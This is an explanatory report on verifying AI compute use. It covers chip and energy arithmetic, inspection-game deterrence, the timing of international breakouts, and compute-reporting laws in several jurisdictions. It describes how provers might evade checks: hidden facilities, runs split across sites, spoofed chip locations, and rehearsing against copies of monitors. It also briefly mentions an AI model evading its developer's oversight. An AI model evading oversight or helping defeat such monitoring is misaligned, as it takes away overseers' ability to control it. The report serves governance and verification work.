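# Verifying the use of AI compute by domestic developers and by covert foreign actors

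## What does it mean to verify the use of AI compute?

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. Some governments now attach duties to any AI model trained with more than a stated amount of compute, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the amount. Someone has to check that such rules are followed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually because it would reveal a violation.

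The verifier is the party that checks whether another party, the prover, is complying. A verifier can be a national regulator, a rival state or an international inspectorate, so whether a developer counts as "domestic" depends on who the verifier is. A developer in Shenzhen, for example, is domestic to China's regulators but foreign to the European Union's.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) treat the operator of a cluster (a group of chips working as one system) as the prover, who must show that it ran no undeclared workloads there. The verifier must establish that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence and that the evidence fits the operator's claims. Verifying compliance with a rule does not establish whether the rule was a good one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International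 Agreements on AI* that a verifier could confirm that a model stayed under some number of operations and still not know whether the limit dealt with the danger it was meant to address.

### Why regulators look at chips

A regulator could in principle monitor any input to an AI system, including data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are the easiest input to govern. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it and nobody can recall it. The United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and failed. A chip is in one place and can do only a limited amount of work at a time, so the capacity one user occupies is unavailable to others. Whoever holds the chip can also shut others out, most crudely by disconnecting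 the network or the power.

The 
size of the facilities also makes verification easier. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips or more, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. Inspectors can count the chips and use the known speed, memory and connection bandwidth of each type to work out what a facility can do.

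A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain, so a verifier who wants to know how many chips exist has few factories to monitor. Sastry and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, held about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a similar supply chain two years later and adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need.

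These are properties of hardware, but most rules concern what people do with it, as Sastry and colleagues concede. An operator might conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a verifier who found it still wouldn't know which models were running there, or whether the chips were doing AI work at all. Counting chips gives an upper limit on what a prover could have done, but establishing what it actually did takes further evidence.

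### From operations to chips to megawatts

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take ten thousand H100s about 290 days, assuming each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. That rate is below the chip's peak speed because chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Together, the chips would do 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finish in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds. Sastry and colleagues give a power figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, which is nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip before networking, storage and cooling.

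| H100s in the run | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Power drawn by the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 1.3 MW |
| 10,000 | about 290 days | 12.8 MW |
| 100,000 | about 29 days | 128 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten round the middle row to 10 MW, which gives an easy figure to remember: 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 MW. Newer chips do more work in less space, so the same number of H100-equivalents can fit into a smaller facility.

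All three rows use the same total energy, nearly 90 gigawatt-hours. A prover can therefore use a smaller facility for longer, and a verifier who knows only a facility's size cannot tell whether a run there has exceeded a limit on total FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres as separate violations. Limits on training runs restrict total FLOP, while limits on data centres restrict capacity, measured in FLOP per second.

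The prover can also split a training run across several small sites. A site with a thousand chips is far too slow on its own, but ten such sites training one model together roughly match the middle row of the table, minus the speed they lose by communicating over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wanted to break a ban on large runs to do this, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres. Baker and colleagues set a higher threshold for their own study, at thousands of chips running for several months.

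The table also shows how long the verifier has to detect a violation. Wasil and colleagues want a warning to come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. The verifier has more than nine months if the violator uses 10,000 chips, and four weeks if the violator uses 100,000.

Converting a power meter reading back into a count of operations is unreliable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a prover can change how much energy each operation uses, so power draw alone places only a weak bound on the work done.

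### Why inference is harder to bound

Training produces or changes a model, while inference runs a finished one, for instance to answer a customer's question. The arithmetic above suits training because a large run is one project with a start and an end, so its compute can be totaled. Inference goes on for as long as people use the model, and most of it is ordinary business. Ten thousand H100s serving customers at the same useful rate would also pass 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, without breaking any rule about training.

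Deployment is also spread out. Sastry and colleagues note that the computers running copies of a model are extremely difficult to find, because a single copy needs relatively little compute. Anyone who obtains the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can start another copy, and thieves or spies may obtain weights that the developer never released. Scher and Thiergart see this as a problem because many rules on deployment would require the verifier to know of every running copy and monitor it. They suggest preventing the weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This plan is reasonable if the weights are still secret, but it doesn't help once they are on the internet.

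Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the legal thresholds now in use count training compute but not inference. This gap matters more as inference contributes more to what AI systems can do. A developer can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses enough compute on inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a training threshold would miss any such shift from training to inference.

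Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Large providers already run the technology behind fifteen of them commercially, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The count of fifteen is somewhat uncertain because most of the ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The finding about states is less surprising, since a state that runs its own servers has no outside provider to report on it.

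Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), notes that software can currently distinguish training from inference by the different patterns they leave on the chips, but that these patterns may converge. If they do, a rule that restricts training but not inference would be hard to apply, even inside a facility that inspectors can enter.

### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, and they derive three tasks from it.

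- **Monitoring known facilities.** The verifier succeeds if no facility under monitoring breaks the rules.
- **Tracking new chips.** The verifier succeeds if all new chips that could add up to a violation go into monitored facilities.
- **Finding undeclared capacity.** The verifier succeeds if it detects all such chips that already exist outside the regime and brings them in.

The tasks depend on one another. If tracking works perfectly, the verifier has to search only for chips that were already in private hands when the agreement began, so the search can in principle finish. If chips escape tracking, the search never ends. If the search fails, even excellent monitoring covers only the compute that the prover chose to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding undeclared capacity to be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small facilities look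 like ordinary buildings.

Baker and colleagues divide the problem a little differently. They separate the uses of compute that a prover declares from those it does not, then split the undeclared uses between known data centres and hidden ones. Monitoring a known site therefore means checking both that the declared work was what the operator claimed and that the chips did nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues, who design a device to record traffic on a data centre's cables, address both problems but exclude hidden chips from their scope.

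One way to address the second question is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has some 88 million chip-hours in a year, so a verifier who has confirmed a little over a fifth of them can rule out a forbidden run at that site within the year. A site with 100,000 H100s has ten times as many chip-hours, so the verifier must confirm about 92% of them. The smaller site would also require about 92% if the limit were 10^25 FLOP. The verifier must also consider sites together, since the unexplained hours at several sites may belong to a single run.

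### From a domestic company to a covert state project

The difficulty of each task depends on what the verifier can compel, and Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods on this basis. Satellite images and customs data need no consent from the suspected state, and belong to what arms-control practice calls national technical means. Inspections require the state to grant access, and reports sent by the chips require the cooperation of chipmakers.

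A company under the verifier's own law is the easiest case. Its data centre has a known address and grid connection, its chip purchases are documented, and the law can require it to hand over records and admit auditors. The verifier can usually find the facility easily, so most of the work is monitoring what happens inside it. The verifier can also use simpler technology because, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise, physical access can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. The company's best chance of cheating is an unreported run on a cluster the regulator already knows about, or on capacity rented elsewhere.

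When a foreign state runs a covert project, the verifier has no records and no right of entry, and the state controls the customs office and the electricity grid. Wasil and colleagues write that such a state could put the data centre underground or inside a power plant, pump the heat into a large body of water, pay through shell companies, use older or locally made chips, and keep the staff small. The verifier's main task is to find undeclared capacity, and tracking new chips helps by limiting how much of it there can be.

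Monitoring also applies at the sites that the same state does declare, but under much worse conditions than at a private company. Scher and Thiergart warn, for example, that a prover who extracted the secret key from a chip could make it report a false location. No agreement between the leading powers yet uses any of these methods. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), American and Chinese officials were preparing in November to discuss safety warnings, ways of testing models and the management of misuse. The article did not list limits on compute among the topics, and the channel the two sides had discussed in September for reporting serious incidents was not yet working.

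Many real provers fall between these two. A foreign firm, for example, can rent cloud capacity without owning any chips. If the cloud provider is under the verifier's law, the case resembles the domestic one, with the provider in the company's place. The provider knows the customer's account and can cut it off, and the task is to monitor who is renting and for what. If the provider is elsewhere, the verifier can't rely on much of this. The chips can all be where their owner said they would be and still be used by the wrong customer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes renting in another jurisdiction as a workaround that defeats checks based on where chips are or how they were shipped.

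Smuggling poses the opposite problem, since the chips themselves go missing on the way to a buyer. The verifier's main task is to track them, and the adversary is usually a trader who has false paperwork but no support from a state laboratory. VOA reports that the United States and nine partner countries pledged in November 2026 to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Once smuggled chips are in use, they become undeclared capacity, and the verifier has to find them by other means.

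The most difficult case is a company that cheats with the help of its own government. The country has the records, auditors and law against false statements that a domestic regulator would want, but all of these now help the prover. A foreign verifier therefore can't rely on the regulator's certificate and has to carry out all three tasks at once, against an opponent with a state's resources and a company's ordinary reasons for owning many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this case out. They assume that states carry out the three tasks successfully, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

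## Why would a company comply, and why might a state cheat?

A verifier does not have to make cheating impossible, only unprofitable. If p is the probability of detection, F the penalty and G the gain, cheating does not pay when

p × F > G.

As an illustration, a company with a turnover of $50 billion might gain $100 million from an unreported training run. A fine of $1 million, close to the maximum under Californian law, would leave it $99 million ahead even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of turnover, close to the maximum under European law, would be $1.5 billion, so cheating would lose money on average if the probability of detection exceeded 100/1,500, or about 7%.

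A percentage fine deters a small company much less. A start-up with a turnover of $200 million would pay $6 million, which is well below the gain. The regulator can also remove the gain, for instance by ordering the company to delete the model. The company then profits only if it isn't caught, and the condition for deterrence becomes p × F > (1 − p) × G. For the large company, this lowers the threshold only from 6.7% to 6.3%. With the $1 million fine, deterrence becomes possible but requires a 99% chance of detection.

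Reaching 7% is harder than it sounds because p covers every step from the first suspicion to the final payment. A regulator that notices three violations in ten, proves half of those and wins half of the appeals ends up at 7.5%. The real figure is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the approaches of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States (whose order President Trump has since revoked) and finds that all three relied on developers to report their own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

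A company can also lower p by splitting a run among several cloud providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay under a bank's reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that providers could probably detect such splitting, but that changes in AI workloads could invalidate the detection method.

The gain also changes over time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Reproducing a capability gets cheaper after someone has demonstrated it, so over time more actors find it worth acquiring. A penalty that deters everyone this year may therefore deter only some of them later. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of compute at which a policy stops working because violations have become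 too small to control.

### What else a company can lose

F includes lost sales as well as fines. Government customers can refuse to buy from a company that breaks the rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, considers authorisation for federal use and industry certification alongside government-enforced standards. Lost sales can be far larger than the fine. If detection would cost the company $1 billion in sales, even the $1 million fine is enough to deter it once p exceeds about 10%.

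Concealing a violation also makes lawsuits more dangerous for the company. If the model later harms someone, the claimant can point to the concealment, and investors who bought shares relying on false statements can sue too. Staff may leave or report the company, and some laws and proposals would pay them for reporting. But these losses occur only if someone finds out, so the expected losses shrink as p falls, just as the expected fine does. A Lawfare article on AI companies that absorb their users' knowledge into later models argues that concern for reputation may not deter a company that expects to stay undetected or has enough market power not to care.

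The wish to see rivals bound works differently, because it reduces the gain from cheating. A company may break a rule mainly because it expects its competitors to do so first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the companies racing towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) as stuck in a collective action problem. It cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. A regulator who can show that everyone is complying removes this defensive reason for cheating, though a company may still be tempted to get ahead of competitors who comply.

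If a company cheats with its government's help, much of F disappears, because its own regulator won't fine it and its courts may not hear the case. It can still suffer losses abroad, for example of customers, suppliers and access to capital, but these may matter little if the government covers them.

### Inspection games

So far p has been a fixed number, but the verifier decides how often to inspect, and the prover takes that into account. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking a party that may have an interest in breaking a legal obligation. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that leads the party to comply.

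Suppose an audit of the large company from the first example costs the regulator $2 million and will find any violation. Catching a violation is worth $200 million to the regulator.

1. If the company expects no audit, it cheats.
2. If the regulator expects cheating, it audits.
3. If the company expects an audit, it complies.
4. If the regulator expects compliance, it saves the $2 million, and the company has reason to cheat again.

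Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them would gain by switching, so both randomise. The regulator audits about 7% of the time, which makes cheating and complying equally attractive to the company. The company cheats 1% of the time, because at that rate an audit's expected benefit equals its cost. If the legislature doubles the fine, the regulator needs to audit only half as often, but surprisingly the company still cheats 1% of the time, because that rate depends on the regulator's costs and benefits.

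The regulator can escape this result by announcing a strategy in advance and binding itself to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. In the example, the regulator announces that it will audit a random 8% of the time and does so even when it expects to find nothing. The company then does better by complying. The promise is hard to keep after years of clean audits, when the money looks wasted. A statutory duty to audit, with a protected budget, makes it more believable.

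Real regulators also have imperfect audits. In 2025, Alvin Moon and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a game-theoretic model of compute governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports two points from it. The first is that the proportion of multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step in multiplying matrices, helps to distinguish AI work from other computing. The second is that checks on a cloud customer's identity and intentions do not depend on a compute threshold, so they can still give the regulator some chance of catching a customer who stays below the threshold at every provider.

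### Why the condition changes for a state

No court has authority over a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce anything by itself. For a state, F is therefore whatever other states decide to do after a violation, rather than a fine, and responding usually harms those states too.

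A state that secretly moves ahead in AI may also expect military or political power, which it cannot price in dollars and which might help it resist punishment afterwards. Analysts at RAND model the race to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that verification alone leaves these payoffs unchanged and that each state would still defect if the other did. A state might therefore cheat out of ambition, or because it believes its rival is already cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the risk of a shared catastrophe to a model of the race and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation, since winning is worth less if the winner may not survive.

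Detection must also come early enough for the other side to respond. A court can fine a company years after a violation, but a state that learns of a secret programme after being overtaken has lost what the agreement was supposed to protect.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a cheating state would take to catch up if two states agreed to pause AI development when one was six months ahead. A follower that secretly resumed would need twelve months, because it would make most of its early progress by learning from the leader and would have less to learn as the gap closed. The leader would have those twelve months to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

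Gan assigns each outcome a value. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 to the state that cheats, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. If the leader detects the breakout in time, it restarts and the cheater gets the 1.0 of an open race. An undetected breakout therefore gains the cheater 0.7 over restraint, while timely detection lowers the value of the breakout by 2.2. Cheating has no expected advantage over restraint once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

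That would deter a state that calculates as the model assumes, but it would do little to stop any other state, since 68% of breakouts would still succeed. Lowering that share to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is about four and a half times the most that either state would pay for in Gan's example. At that maximum, about half of all breakouts would still succeed at the start of the pause.

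The time available also shrinks because both states keep installing chips during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up faster, even though the capability gap has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time to a finding, if monitoring is just enough to deter | Would both states pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | yes |
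| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | no |

A one-in-three chance of an early finding is enough to deter, so the average time to a finding can be longer than the time to catch up. A rule that inspectors must detect any breakout within a year would work in the first row but not in the second, where a finding after ten months would meet the rule but come too late. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the states never agree.

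These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes without evidence and took much of the rest from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive, even though the leader still reaches the most advanced level first in the same calculation. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. If the states keep adding chips, inspectors have to get faster over time. They would also have to be faster from the outset if the rivals were more closely matched. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

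### Is one catch enough?

Many designs for monitoring data centres assume a covert adversary, a prover who accepts monitoring but cheats wherever the risk of detection is low. The argument is that such a prover is easy to defend against because it has to succeed every time to stay hidden, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind exposure can try again after every failure. Inspectors can therefore check a small random sample and rely on fear of detection to deter cheating elsewhere. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), on searching for nuclear warheads in orbit, notes that most verification regimes use some random sampling, and that inspections deter through the risk of discovery as well as by giving assurance. The IAEA's system for the Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on the same principle.

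The arithmetic partly supports the claim. Suppose inspectors check a random 10% of a data centre's records and recognise every false one they see. The prover needs a certain number of false records to hide a training run.

| False records | Chance that inspectors find at least one | Chance that they find at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 88% | 32% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 89% |

The covert-adversary argument, in the middle column, applies only if one false record is enough to convict. But a mismatch can also come from a faulty chip or a bug in the inspectors' software. A system that screens a million workloads a day and is wrong once in a million will average one false alarm a day, so a verifier that accuses after a single mismatch will soon accuse honest provers. If it waits for three mismatches, a prover with ten false records will probably escape, when a single-mismatch rule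 would probably have caught it. The two sides can reduce the problem by testing the system together beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like. However, a state can also prepare to cheat by building a copy of the monitoring equipment and practising on it until an attack works reliably.

A state that is caught cheating still has choices. It can deny the finding and call the evidence forged or the result of espionage. It can also delay, which may give it enough time to finish. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the twelfth month needs 8.6 months to catch up. If inspectors find the programme after five months and the two governments then argue about access for three, the leader has less than three weeks left to act. The state can also withdraw from the agreement openly, because it may no longer need secrecy when it is close to its goal.

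The covert-adversary assumption depends on how much exposure would harm the cheater. It suits a company under the verifier's own law, because a court can seize records, halt a run and impose a penalty that the company can't refuse. It holds for a state only while the state would lose more from exposure than from stopping. A catch rate of 99.5% at a monitored data centre also doesn't help the verifier detect cheating at a hidden one.

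### What would make a response credible

Finding a violation and responding to it are separate tasks. According to Gan, a 1989 American government assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating and having countermeasures ready in time.

The response must first be one that the victim would actually choose. In Gan's model, the response is to restart AI development. The victim gains from restarting when the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and danger of a race, as in the main example (1.2 against 0.8). But the threat weakens as racing gets more dangerous. Under the risks in the underlying scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible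 only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The people most worried about AI therefore have particular reason to want a response other than a race.

Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans, export controls on chips and the inputs for making them, and, if necessary, the disruption of a dangerous project. These measures differ greatly in speed. Sanctions may take longer to work than the response window allows, and export controls restrict future chips but not those already running. Disruption could be fast, but it could also start a war, and a government might reasonably hesitate to order it on uncertain evidence. Remotely disabling chips would be a middle option, since it keeps some leverage after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that other states would reject an off switch controlled by one country alone.

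Speed depends heavily on preparation. Gan's agreement lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9 if the leader needs one month to restart, and 10.9 months if it needs two. The parties would therefore benefit from agreeing beforehand on what counts as a serious anomaly, how soon inspectors must get access, and what happens if they don't get it. An automatic step, such as suspending chip deliveries when access is late, would make delay less useful to a cheater without anyone having to prove guilt first.

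A larger lead also gives more time. IFP, an American think tank, recommends extending the United States' lead for this reason and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute unilaterally. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race also has less to gain from the agreement. When Gan raises the leader's share of control after a race from 50% to 55%, the follower is more tempted to break out, and the agreement lasts only 10.8 months.

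### Rewards for compliance

A reward that the prover loses if caught cheating has the same effect as a penalty, and a state can often withdraw a benefit more easily than it can punish. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Chips and cloud services suit this purpose because the supplier can provide them a little at a time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an existing version of this arrangement, in which Chinese companies rent American cloud capacity. This gives the United States government a view of their activities and leverage it can use later. The same access also lets those companies do more AI work, which is why Congress is debating whether to restrict it. The reward has to be valuable enough that the recipient wants to keep it, but not so useful that it helps the recipient cheat.

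Shared safety research avoids part of this problem. In a variant of Gan's model, both states commit to the same safety research and verify it along with the pause. This makes compliance safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Gan assumes that the research does not speed up AI development, which may be hard to ensure.

States also weigh what inspectors might learn. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, while *The Manhattan Trap* points out that checks on a technology with many civilian and military uses are likely to expose sensitive information. It still expects states to accept a fairly high risk of exposure in a treaty on superintelligence, because the benefit would be so large.

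Safe harbours reward a prover for reporting its own violations. Suppose the large company discovers that an employee has run an unreported training job. If it stays silent, it faces a 7% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, an expected cost of $105 million. It will report the job if the reduced fine is below $105 million. But if the reduced fine is also below the $100 million gain, a company could cheat on purpose, confess and still profit. The regulator can prevent this by restricting the safe harbour to accidents, or by making the company give up whatever it gained.

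A safe harbour could also be useful between states, because prompt reports of honest mistakes would show inspectors what ordinary errors look like. An unexplained mismatch that nobody reported would then deserve more suspicion. This works only if states are not sanctioned for reporting a mistake early, and if repeated "accidents" eventually lead to sanctions.

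## How do governments monitor developers under their own law?

Governments mostly monitor AI developers by making them report on themselves. The developer works out whether it has crossed a threshold, writes the reports and, in a few places, hires someone to check them. The European Union, China and three American states each have such a system. The systems require different information, and only some let the government check what developers report.

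### Who has to report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The full duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need only provide a basic transparency report for each new model, report serious incidents promptly and be honest about catastrophic risk.

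New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests. The New York act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois phases in its duties between January 2027 and January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

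A start-up with rich investors could train a model using 10^26 operations before it had any revenue, so it would not meet the revenue test for a large developer. The run would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour. The start-up would still have to report under California law, but the penalty clause, reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large developers.

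The EU AI Act has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

China's rules apply regardless of how much compute a developer uses. Under measures in force since 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. The filing is due within ten working days of launch. The measures exclude companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

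Where a compute threshold applies, the developer calculates how much compute it used. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American states' threshold. Later training by trial and error might add 2 × 10^25 and push the total over the threshold, because the state laws also count later modifications.

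Borderline cases depend on what other compute counts toward the total. Developers now run inference on finished models to generate training data for new ones. The EU Act's recitals count this compute. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention generated data. A developer could therefore reasonably report a model to the EU but not to California, even if the two thresholds were the same.

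### What the regulator learns

California uses compute to decide which developers must report, but its law does not require them to disclose how much they used. The transparency report includes details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. New York will also require large developers to register, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists the required information as business names, addresses, owners and three contacts. A regulator could have all of this and still not know whether a company had trained a second model above the compute threshold.

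California's legislature seems to have recognized part of the problem. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered.

The EU asks for more, requiring a provider's technical documentation to state how much compute the training used, how long it took and how much energy it consumed. The Commission's AI Office can demand these documents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California makes developers publish their transparency reports, while comparable disclosures in Europe go directly to regulators. Publication allows journalists and competitors to spot false claims, but companies will put less in a document that everyone can read.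 California lets companies redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full version for five years.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce these duties, though providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can evaluate a model through its ordinary interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also compare the compute figure with the energy and training time in the same documentation, so a false figure would have to be consistent with both to pass this check. None of this gives the Commission an independent count of the operations in a training run.

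Chinese regulators can inspect as well. A provider must cooperate and explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. These requirements fit a system that mainly regulates content. An inspector could presumably ask about chips, but the measures set no compute limit to check the answer against.

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that was closer to compute verification than any of the three state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could theoretically reach 10^20 operations per second, which is roughly 100,000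 H100s at their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The cluster reports, which the state laws do not require, would have given the government something to compare with the developers' own accounts.

### What a false report costs

| | Who must report | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
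|---|---|---|---|
| California | Above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Same | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, from 2027–28 | Same | Annual private audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Commission may evaluate the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
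| China | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Assessment and inspection | Suspension; fines up to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules |

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a developer's false statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The legislature softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and making some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

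A developer that lies repeatedly can be fined more, though perhaps not much more. Suppose a large developer sends the state four false quarterly summaries in a year. If a court counts each as a separate violation, the maximum fine is $4 million in California. It would be $10 million at the New York rates that BillTrack50 gives, which Illinois matches. No court has yet decided how to count such violations. New York adds $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, according to PolicyRisk, or $365,000 over a year. Only the European fine would be large for the company with a $50 billion turnover in the earlier example. Giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information is itself a ground for that fine.

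California and New York also penalise large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. This gives published promises some force, but it also rewards vague ones. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise to run a specific test before every internal release.

### Models used only inside the company

Most of the public duties begin when a company releases a model. California defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer can therefore train a model above 10^26 operations, use it internally for months to write code or do research, and publish no transparency report on it. The European duties apply when a model is placed on the EU market, so they largely do not cover models that stay inside the company. China's measures also exclude such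 models.

The American state laws partly close this gap. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule and need only notify the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state agency helps decide later changes to the schedule.

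These summaries are confidential and cover only what the developer chose to assess. Neither law requires developers to report how many copies of a model they run internally or how much compute those copies use. A company might train a model within the rules and then use 50,000 chips to run it on AI research. The regulator would receive only a quarterly summary of risks, with no measure of how fast the research was progressing. This is another case of the inference problem, but with no customers who might notice something.

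A developer working for its own government may be even less visible. The version of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. It also doesn't count lawful activity by the federal government as a catastrophic risk.

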